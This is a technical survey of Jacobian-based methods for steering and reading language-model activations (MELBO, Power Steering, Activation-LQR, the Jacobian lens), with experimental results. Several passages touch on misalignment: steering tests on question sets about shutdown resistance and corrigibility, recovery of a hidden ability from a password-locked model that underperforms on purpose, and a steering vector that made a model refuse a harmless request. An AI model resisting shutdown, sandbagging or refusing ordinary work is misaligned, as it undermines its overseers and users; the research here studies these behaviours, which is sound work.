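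For larger steps, curvature can change which direction is best. Suppose the target activations change by (θ₁, θ₂²). At R = 0.5, a step along the first coordinate changes the target by 0.5, and a step along the second changes it by 0.25. At R = 2, the changes are 2 and 4, so the second direction is better. This can't be seen from the Jacobian at zero, where the second direction has a singular value of 0. A gated neuron behaves roughly like the second coordinate if both of its readings start at zero and rise together.

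Singular vectors also have no preferred sign, since v and −v have equally large linear effects. In the two-neuron example, the first right singular vector at (1, 1) is (0.954, −0.301), with a singular value of 1.660. Adding this vector raises the output by 2.19, while subtracting it lowers it by only 0.95. MELBO measures the actual change, so it would give the positive sign. The best direction at length 1, (0.892, −0.452), raises the output by 2.22, so the singular vector is almost as good here.

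In 2024, Mack tried a calculation equivalent to finding the Jacobian's singular vectors on one prompt in a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The resulting directions had no interesting effect at any vector length, so Mack concluded that full optimization was necessary. Later experiments on larger models led to a different conclusion.

### Block power iteration

Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), call their version of the method Power Steering, after the power iteration that finds the vectors. They tested it on Qwen3-14B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. If a researcher adds the same vector at every position of a 50-token prompt and measures the change at every position, the Jacobian has 256,000 rows and 5,120 columns, or 1.3 billion entries. Block power iteration finds the top k right singular vectors without building this matrix:

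1. Choose k random vectors at the source layer and make them perpendicular and of length 1.
2. Multiply each vector by J, then by Jᵀ.
3. Make the results perpendicular again by subtracting from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones, and rescale them to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, about five times in all.
5. Collect the vectors as the columns of a matrix V, compute the small k × k matrix VᵀJᵀJV, and use its eigenvectors to rotate the columns into individual singular vectors.

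Without step 3, all k vectors would turn toward the first singular vector. Step 5 is needed because the earlier steps may find the right k-dimensional space before they separate the directions within it. The eigenvalues of the small matrix are the squares of the singular values.

Ordinary backpropagation computes Jᵀu. To get Jv from backpropagation too, the code computes Jᵀu for an arbitrary u, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates the result with respect to u. Each round then takes one forward and three backward passes. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) instead estimates Jv by finite differences for an image generator. It uses five rounds at the first steering step but only two at later steps, because each later search starts from the previous result.

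According to Ayyub and Strand, the method takes roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers. This figure appears to count a pass over all k vectors as one, so the amount of arithmetic still grows with k. With 12 vectors, the method takes the equivalent of about 180 single-vector passes, compared with 5,120 to compute every column of the Jacobian.

The method converges faster when the gaps between singular values are larger. With a single vector, each round multiplies the unwanted second component, relative to the first, by the square of the ratio of the second singular value to the first. Five rounds shrink that component to 11% of its initial relative size if the second singular value is 80% of the first, but only to 82% if it is 98% of the first. *Power Steering*, a blog post on the method, reports that the singular values after about the fifth are nearly equal, which makes the later vectors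 noisy. Carrying a few extra vectors through the iteration helps, but individual vectors with almost equal singular values are still poorly defined, so two runs can return different ones.

### Choosing layers, positions, prompts and scale

By default, Mack's MELBO used the eighth layer as the source and the eighth from the end as the target. Power iteration is fast enough to test every pair instead. *Power Steering* describes a search of all layer pairs in Qwen3-8B, using one prompt and 12 vectors per pair, that took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. The search ranked vectors by the KL divergence between the model's steered and unsteered predictions, and generated text only where the divergence exceeded 0.5. Source layers in the middle of the model had the most consistent effects, while those in the last third had less effect.

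The source layer seems to affect the top singular vector more than the target layer does. For one prompt, the top vectors from layer 14 to layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96, whereas the top vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions.

The researcher also has to choose which token positions to include when measuring a direction's effect. Including the whole prompt can favor directions that mainly change activations at positions with little influence on the answer. MELBO can instead include only the last few positions, such as the marker where the assistant's turn begins.

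With several prompts, one can sum the matrices JᵀJ from each prompt, which adds up the squared changes. Summing the Jacobians instead would let opposite effects cancel. For example, if a direction raises a target activation by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, the effects sum to zero but their squares sum to 2.

Most experiments in *Power Steering* scaled the steering vector to a fixed length of 10, but the norm of the MLP output in Qwen3-8B ranges from about 5 in early layers to 700 in late ones. The fixed length made the text incoherent when the source layer was early and had little effect when it was late. Setting the length to 35% of the residual stream's norm fixed both problems.

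### Power Steering, MELBO and CAA in Qwen3-14B

Ayyub and Strand compared the three methods on seven sets of questions that Anthropic wrote to test for risky tendencies in advanced AI. They measured the effect by the difference between the logits of the two possible answers at the first token of the response, and also had another language model judge the full answers that the model generated.

Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than CAA on the questions they were meant for, and their effects transferred better to the other question sets. Power Steering came close to MELBO on the logit metric. MELBO did modestly better on generated answers, but Power Steering took a fraction of the computation.

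The results support using singular vectors as a fast substitute for MELBO's optimization. They don't show that the linear approximation is accurate at the vector lengths used, because a vector can steer well even if the model's response is very different from what the Jacobian predicts. The small gap on generated answers may reflect this difference, since nonlinear effects can accumulate more when the model writes a long answer with the vector added at each token.

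An earlier experiment in *Power Steering* examines two of the question sets in more detail. One tests corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to let people correct or replace it, and the other tests resistance to being shut down. The unsupervised methods each produced 12 candidate vectors from layer 7 to layer 32. The author chose one vector from each method based on how much and how consistently it shifted the logits on evaluation questions. CAA produced a single vector at layer 22 from 150 labeled prompts.

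Choosing the best of 12 vectors gives the unsupervised methods an advantage over CAA, especially if the choice and the final test use the same questions. The unsupervised methods also needed labels to choose a vector, though not to find the candidates. A fairer test would select the vectors on one set of questions and compare the methods on another.

All the methods shifted the typical answer, but many individual answers stayed on the wrong side. Combining the Jacobians of 32 prompts from both question sets worked about as well as using one prompt, so more varied prompts didn't improve generalization. CAA steered less strongly but never kept the model from choosing an answer, whereas the other methods often produced unclear answers at large scales, usually with only one sign of the vector. The author suspects that the Qwen models saw these question sets in training, which could make the behavior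 unusually easy to steer.

### Prompting a base model to work step by step

*Power Steering* also tested whether singular vectors could bring out an ability that a model has but doesn't use. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training, received questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" after examples that gave the answer immediately. It copied this pattern and answered correctly about 6% of the time.

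Among all 378 layer pairs, the best vector was the second singular vector of the Jacobian from layer 7 to layer 25. When steered with this vector, the model wrote out a = 11, b = 9 and then 99. The table compares it with another successful vector, the second singular vector from layer 9 to layer 18.

| Vector added | Questions like those in the search | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Hard word problems |
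|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Layers 7 to 25 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
| Layers 9 to 18 | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The first vector scored 90% in the search but 80% on similar questions in the table. A drop like this is common after choosing the best of many candidates. The gains on other arithmetic formats are too large to be explained by selection. But both vectors hurt performance on hard word problems, possibly because the author tuned their length for the original format.

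The vectors seem to have changed how the model approached the question. They probably didn't add arithmetic skill, because the model could already multiply two numbers with 97.5% accuracy when asked directly. Even without steering, the component of the MLP output along the first vector was 3.7 times as large as along a random direction on arithmetic prompts, but only 0.6 times as large on word problems unrelated to math. Steering with a singular vector may therefore strengthen something the model already computes.

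### When features are not perpendicular

In a later post, *Deep causal transcoding*, Mack gave a reason why singular vectors may not match the model's features. Suppose several features act independently between the source and target layers. Each one reads an input direction v, applies a nonlinear function f and writes an output direction u, so the total change is

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ f(v · θ) u

The singular vectors of the Jacobian are guaranteed to recover these features only if the input directions are perpendicular to each other, the output directions are too, and the singular values are all different. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their input directions can't all be perpendicular.

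For example, suppose two equally strong features read the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and write to perpendicular outputs. The right singular vectors are (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894), the normalized sum and difference of the two read directions. Steering with the first activates both features, and steering with the second raises one while lowering the other. If the features correspond to different behaviors, neither singular vector isolates a single behavior.

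Mack's alternative fits a small network with one hidden layer to the map from source to target. Its hidden units can have overlapping input directions, and the best version uses an exponential activation function, which brings in derivatives of every order. The training algorithm needs only ordinary gradients. For a 7-billion-parameter model and one prompt, it learned 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one H100 GPU.

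Mack tested the method on a math model that other researchers had trained to give poor answers unless the prompt contained a password. Mack used eight questions to learn vectors and 32 more to choose the best one. On 100 test questions, this vector raised accuracy without the password from 3% to 23%, compared with 65% with the password. The result shows that an added vector can recover part of a hidden ability. Mack reported only the exponential version on this task, so the test doesn't show whether singular vectors would have failed.

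### Steering as optimal control

Adding a vector at one layer relies on later layers to carry its effect forward usefully. Skifstad and colleagues use Jacobians to plan the intervention across all layers. Their method, Activation-LQR, treats each layer as a time step and adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from control engineering.

Let z_k be the activation entering layer k at the last token position, and u_k the vector the controller adds after that layer. The controller linearizes each layer around the average activation z̄_k from examples of the desired behavior:

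δz_{k+1} ≈ A_k δz_k + u_k

Here δz_k is the deviation from the target path and A_k is the layer's Jacobian. The regulator chooses the u_k that minimize the sum over layers of

δz_kᵀ Q δz_k + u_kᵀ R u_k

where the matrix Q sets the penalty for missing the target and R the penalty for intervening. Working backward from the last layer, where S equals Q, it computes

K_k = (S_{k+1} + R)⁻¹ S_{k+1} A_k

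S_k = A_kᵀ S_{k+1} (A_k − K_k) + Q

The matrix S_k measures the penalty that a deviation at layer k will have accumulated by the end, and the correction is u_k = −K_k δz_k. In one dimension with Q = R = 1, suppose each layer multiplies a deviation by 1.2. For a deviation of 1, the last correction has size 0.60 and the one before it 0.76, because an error left uncorrected earlier would keep growing. If each layer instead halves the deviation, the corrections are only 0.25 and 0.26, because the model will remove most of the error without the controller.

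For steering, the targets come from contrasting prompts, much as in CAA. At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues compute the difference between the average activations for desired and undesired text, with length μ_k and unit direction v_k. The target is for the component of z_k along v_k to equal λμ_k, where λ sets the steering strength. The correction becomes

u_k = (λμ_k − v_k · z_k) K_k v_k

The method therefore needs labeled examples to choose the feature. The Jacobians determine only how to move the activation toward the target. Because they are fixed in advance, K_k v_k is a constant vector for each layer, and only its multiplier depends on the current activation. Skifstad and colleagues list the memory needed for the K_k matrices as a limitation, but once the matrices have been computed, steering a single feature requires storing only one vector per layer.

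### How much the Jacobians improve the controller

Skifstad and colleagues tested the controller on prompts that tend to produce toxic text and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The most useful comparison is with a PID controller with the same targets. It uses the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, but no Jacobians. Each cell below gives the results for the original model, the PID controller and Activation-LQR, in that order.

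| Model | Toxic continuations | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% / 0.80% / 0.18% | 48.6 / 58.3 / 67.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% / 0.66% / 0.12% | 46.2 / 63.0 / 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26% / 0.60% / 0.12% | 53.2 / 61.5 / 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% / 0.28% / 0.22% | 55.3 / 78.5 / 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.64% / 2.32% / 1.12% | – |

The targets and feedback account for much of the improvement, since the PID controller has both. Adding the Jacobians raised the truthfulness score by almost 15 points in Qwen2.5-14B but by less than one point in Llama 3 8B. For toxicity in Qwen2.5-32B, the two controllers' results differ by no more than the variation between runs. The lowest toxicity rates are also based on few toxic continuations, since 0.12% is 6 of 5,000.

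The toxicity vectors also worked on a second dataset, where they cut Llama 3 8B's share of toxic continuations from 7.18% to 0.24%.

Stronger steering had side effects. The toxicity controller raised the perplexity of the generated text, measured with another model, from 8.95 to 12.26 in Gemma 2 2B and from 8.96 to 22.35 in Qwen2.5-3B. Skifstad and colleagues could not explain the increase in Qwen2.5-3B. The truthfulness controller lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 7 percentage points in both the 14B and 32B Qwen models. The results also depend on λ, Q and R, which the researchers tuned for each application.

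Because it uses feedback, the controller relies less on accurate Jacobians than a single steering vector does. If a layer's response differs from its linear approximation, the next layer's measurement of v_k · z_k includes the resulting error along the feature direction, and the controller can correct it. The controller can't detect unwanted changes in other directions, because its multiplier depends only on this component.

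### Large steps and directions without a clear meaning

Power Steering makes a single large change with no such correction. A length of 35% of the residual stream's norm is well beyond the small steps at which the linear approximation was accurate in the tests in earlier sections. In *Deep causal transcoding*, Mack even chooses the length so that the linear prediction is noticeably wrong, on the theory that the model's important computations are nonlinear. Singular vectors still work at such lengths, but this is an experimental result that one could not have predicted from the Jacobian alone.

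Singular values can also mislead when the model's output barely changes near the starting activation and then jumps. The Jacobian then ranks directions by their small effects on this initial plateau, and the direction with the largest effect there may not be the one that reaches a jump soonest. Running the step-size test at the intended length, with each sign, shows whether the singular value predicts the vector's strength.

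Strong amplification also doesn't guarantee meaningful behavior. In the arithmetic experiment, the second singular vector from layer 7 to layer 25 helped, while the post labeled the first one "bad". In the corrigibility experiment, the selected vector was number 9, counting from 0, well into the range where singular values are nearly equal. Vector 10 for another pair of layers sometimes made Qwen3-8B decline a harmless request to write a letter as a Victorian lighthouse keeper. Some vectors with a large effect on the model's predictions changed only the formatting or produced one nonsensical token before an ordinary answer. Researchers therefore have to test vectors well down the list and read the text the model produces with each one.

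Singular vectors depend on how one measures length. Suppose two directions have singular values of 5 and 1, but real activations typically vary by 0.1 along the first and by 10 along the second. A change of typical size then has an effect of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 along the first direction and 1 × 10 = 10 along the second, so the ranking reverses. Rescaling the source activations by their typical variation before computing singular vectors would favor changes that resemble those in real text, but could miss behaviors that ordinary text never triggers.

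The same issue arises at the target, where a large change in activations may have little effect on the output. *An exploration of the j lens* instead uses the Jacobian from a layer to the logits, so its singular vectors are the directions with the largest linear effect on the logits. But logits of very unlikely tokens can change a lot without affecting what the model writes. *FishBack* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the change in the predicted probabilities. For a small step δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

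½ δᵀ Jᵀ H J δ

where H is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted distribution is to each change in the model's final values. The top eigenvectors of JᵀHJ are then the directions that change the predictions most.

*FishBack* steers in 30 steps and updates H at each one, but computes its approximation of J only once. Recomputing the approximation at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results. *FishBack* attributes the lower accuracy to noise in the repeated estimates, so the finding doesn't mean the true Jacobian stayed constant across the steps.

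Jacobians can also provide a starting point for a search that uses finite steps. Mack's algorithm computes approximate singular vectors from only 32 random combinations of the target activations, then adjusts them using gradients at the intended vector length. This keeps most of the linear method's speed and lets the search find directions that matter only for larger changes.

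## Averaging Jacobians over many prompts to read intermediate layers

The Jacobians in the previous sections describe how a model responds on one or a few prompts. Averaging Jacobians over many varied prompts gives a single matrix per layer that researchers can apply to any activation from that layer. They use it to translate activations in the middle of a model into words.

Averaging Jacobians over many prompts keeps effects that are the same across prompts and cancels those that vary. This cancellation was a drawback in the search for steering directions, but here the purpose of averaging is to remove effects specific to one context.

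The averaged Jacobian is no longer the tangent at any input. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is near −1 on nine of ten prompts and near 3 on the tenth. Its slope is 0 on the nine and 1 on the tenth, so the average slope is 0.1, which is not its slope on any of the prompts. The average also underestimates large changes. Moving the pre-activation from −1 to 3 raises the output by 3, but the average slope predicts a rise of 0.4.

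### Linear relation decoding

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues tested whether one linear map could take a model from the subject of a fact to its object. They averaged the Jacobian from the subject's representation s to the object's representation over several examples of the same relation, and predicted the object with

β W s + b

where W is the averaged Jacobian and b is a constant vector. They needed a factor β greater than 1 because W alone underestimated how much the object's representation changes from one subject to another. In the ReLU example, the right factor would be 7.5.

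*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) gives the example of a "plays instrument" map that produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". The paper's own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, was developed at Anthropic and averages Jacobians over all kinds of text instead of one relation.

### Computing the Jacobian lens

Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t. The J-lens matrix for layer ℓ is

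J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

The average covers effects on the same position and all later ones, so the matrix reflects words the model might say later as well as the next word. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 128-token sequences of text similar to pretraining data.

The calculation takes one backward pass per dimension of the final stream. For dimension i, the code sets that dimension's gradient to 1 at every position and backpropagates, which gives row i of the matrix for every earlier layer at once. A model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 prompts. Ten prompts were enough to beat the two older methods described below, and more prompts brought modest gains.

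The published pseudocode sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If every pair of positions counts equally, this multiplies the matrix by about 64 for 128-token sequences. The factor doesn't affect the words read out, because the readout normalizes the vector, but it would matter to someone using the matrix to predict the size of an effect.

To read an activation, we multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's final normalization and unembedding, and sort the tokens by score:

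lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ associated with one token, called a J-lens vector.

The Jacobian stops at the final residual stream, before the normalization. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging derivatives of the logits would give a different result, because the derivative of the normalization depends on the context. In Gemma 4 31B, a direction with a large effect on the final residual stream may also barely change the logits, because the gain of the final normalization shrinks some directions about 30 times as much as others.

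### Comparison with the logit lens and tuned lens

The logit lens applies the final normalization and unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. This assumes that all layers represent a concept along the same direction. The tuned lens instead trains a matrix and a constant for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

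Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably in all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. On one prompt in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but gave fragments such as "vah" earlier. The tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the model, so it didn't show the steps leading to it.

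Through most of the layers, the J-lens was worse at predicting the model's next token than the logit lens and the tuned lens. This is partly expected, because J_ℓ h_ℓ leaves out the constant term of a linear approximation, which can matter a great deal for prediction. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens almost entirely because of its constant term.

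### Swapping concepts

Reading a word from an activation doesn't show that the model uses the concept it names, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the activations. To swap two concepts, they projected the activation onto the plane spanned by the concepts' J-lens vectors, wrote the projection as a combination of those vectors, and exchanged the two coefficients. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. They applied the swap at every token position, usually over a range of layers.

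For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the intermediate swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

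In another test, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that imply it. They then split this representation into a part that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the edit from changing the concept's J-lens coefficients.

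Because these edits are large, they support the directions that the J-lens finds but not its predictions of effect sizes. In a test that swapped countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector.

A concept can also be readable without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, although "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in both tasks. Gurnee and colleagues relate this difference to global workspace theory, an account of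 conscious access in humans, but take no position on subjective experience.

### Freezing attention and other variants

The standard J-lens differentiates through the attention weights, so it includes how a small change in an activation alters those weights in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues also computed a version with the attention weights frozen. This version recovered intermediate concepts about as well, and removing its directions sometimes had a larger effect on the model's output. The readouts therefore seem to depend mainly on the information that attention moves rather than on changes in the attention weights.

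Using the median instead of the mean made little difference. Stopping at the second-to-last layer helped slightly, possibly because the last block mostly adjusts the next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues used that layer as the default for Sonnet 4.5.

### When an average Jacobian equals a best-fit line

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the J-lens to the best-fit linear map. If the activations h follow a normal distribution, then for a smooth function f,

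average of J(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right side is the least-squares slope. The proof uses integration by parts to move the derivative from f to the probability density of h. For a normal distribution, the derivative of the log density is linear in h, which turns the average slope into a covariance. For the Swish neuron in the first section, the best-fit slope and the average tangent slope are both 0.5.

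The average Jacobian and the best linear map can differ greatly when the inputs are not normally distributed. For the ReLU neuron whose input is usually near −1 and occasionally near 3, the average slope is 0.1 and the best-fit slope is 0.75. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the normal approximation in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* because a few activations in transformers are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In that case, a low error for the best linear map is only weak evidence that the J-lens is accurate.

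Ostrow and colleagues also compared average Jacobians with individual ones in four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using text that ranged from Wikipedia articles to recipes. The singular values and singular vectors of the average Jacobian had a different pattern from those of the individual Jacobians.

For example, suppose the Jacobian doubles the first coordinate and deletes the second on half of the prompts, and does the reverse on the other half. The average leaves both coordinates unchanged, so its singular values are both 1, while every individual Jacobian has singular values 2 and 0. The average therefore doesn't show that the Jacobian deletes one coordinate on every prompt.

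### Which directions survive averaging

Ostrow and colleagues show that the length of J_ℓ v, for a direction v of length 1, is the product of three factors:

- the average size of the response to v
- how consistent the response is across later token positions
- how consistent it is across contexts

For example, suppose one direction always produces the same response of length 1. Another produces a response of length 5 that points one way in 55% of prompts and the opposite way in 45%. Their average responses have lengths 1 and 0.5, so the J-lens favors the first direction even though the second has five times the effect on each prompt.

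Averaging over later positions similarly favors information that stays relevant for many tokens, such as a document's topic, over grammatical details that change with each word. None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a few J-lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variance at any layer but have a large effect on answers.

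To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which they could control each factor. The order of the features in the J-lens matched the predictions, except in one of the runs that varied consistency across positions. Nobody has yet tested whether the three factors predict which concepts the J-lens finds in a large language model.

The average also depends on which pairs of positions dominate it. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. They kept only the largest 20% and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected concept was among the top ten words. The average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, but it fell to 16.5 when they kept only 1%. Results on multi-step questions did not improve. The test also had no control words, so a lens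 that shows the same words everywhere could score well.

Averaging Jacobians over similar activations is a compromise between using one global average and computing a separate Jacobian for each input. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster and combines the eight matrices with learned weights.

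### Long distances and looped transformers

For a single prompt, multiplying the Jacobians of successive parts of a model gives the Jacobian of the whole. This doesn't hold for Jacobians averaged over prompts. Suppose two successive layers both have slope 0 on the same half of the prompts and slope 2 on the other half. The combined slope is 0 or 4, with an average of 2, but the product of the two average slopes is 1.

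*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured this difference in an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, and in two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeats a four-layer core 16 times. The table gives the cosine similarity between the average Jacobian of a long stretch of layers and the product of the average Jacobians of its two parts.

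| Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, split at the end of a loop | 0.94–1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, split at layer 24 | 0.69–0.95 |
| Huginn-0125, split at the end of a repetition | 0.25–0.84 |

Average Jacobians for separate parts of Qwen or Huginn are therefore not safe to multiply together.

Wang and Reid also found that individual Jacobians agree near the target layer but cancel more as the distance grows. Across 39 layers of Qwen, the J-lens readout matched the model's top next token only 2% of the time. The average Jacobian could still carry specific concepts across those layers, such as "Italy" for a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot".

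In Ouro, the averaged Jacobian lost "Italy" over a similar distance across a loop boundary, although it preserved the activation as a whole better than in Qwen. Training makes the end of each loop directly readable as a next-token prediction, and Wang and Reid argue that the next loop then converts this into a new internal form. The activations on both sides of the boundary contained "Italy", so the J-lens can miss a concept that the model represents.

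In Huginn, the average Jacobian worked over only about two repetitions, so Wang and Reid computed separate lenses for different target depths. Concepts seemed to accumulate with depth when the targets were unevenly spaced, but this trend disappeared when every activation was about equally far from its target.

### Results in open models

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. In GPT-2 Small, it ranked the model's own next token lower at all 11 layers tested, and using 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help. In GPT-2 Medium, it ranked that token lower at 22 of 23 layers. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose.

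These results don't contradict the main findings on Claude, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at next-token prediction. The GPT-2 test didn't measure how well the lens recovers intermediate concepts, and it didn't use interventions. It does show that a correct implementation can perform poorly in a small model.

Part of the problem may come from a few directions with very large effects. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence, where activations are often unusually large, improved the typical rank in the early layers of GPT-2 Small from about 8,300 to 400, which was still much worse than the logit lens. In GPT-2 Medium, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ also improved next-token prediction. A large enough multiple turns the J-lens into the logit lens, so the mixture could match the logit lens even if J_ℓ contributed nothing. At layer 12, however,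 the mixture scored slightly higher than the logit lens (0.294 versus 0.275) in a small sample.

Results were better in larger open models. A lens averaged over only 25 prompts reproduced several of the Claude findings in Qwen 3.6 27B. But on some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so those swaps don't show that the model used a separate intermediate step. In a fuller set of experiments on the same model, Wang and Reid found unspoken concepts mainly between layers 24 and 48 of its 64 layers.

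### What to check first

When a word appears in a J-lens readout, it supports the claim that the activation contains something that makes the model more likely to say that word in many contexts. Readouts are a good way to generate hypotheses about a particular prompt, but they don't show that the model used the concept there. A word's absence is even weaker evidence, because the standard J-lens covers only concepts with single-token names and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers.

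The first check should be an intervention, because it tests the claim directly and takes only a few forward passes. The researcher should choose the replacement concept and predict the new answer in advance, then compare the result with that of swapping in an unrelated concept at the same strength. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the model may rebuild the original concept after the edit. This happens in Ouro's later loops, so Wang and Reid had to repeat the edit in every remaining loop.

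When a swap fails, the gradient on that single prompt can help explain why. It gives an attribution patching estimate of how much the swap changes the difference between the old and new answers' logits. If the estimate is near zero everywhere, the average direction probably has little effect on this prompt, although saturation could also hide an effect. If the estimate is large but the swap does nothing, curvature is a likelier cause, and smaller edits can test this.

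If the claim goes beyond one prompt, for example that a word in the readout reveals a certain behavior, the next step is to test it on held-out prompts. The test also needs control words, because a lens that mostly shows common tokens can score well without reading anything specific. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses the J-lens to test whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original view. As a control, it subtracts the rate at which an unrelated entity appears among the top 100 tokens. It also recomputes the lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the available lens came from the base model.
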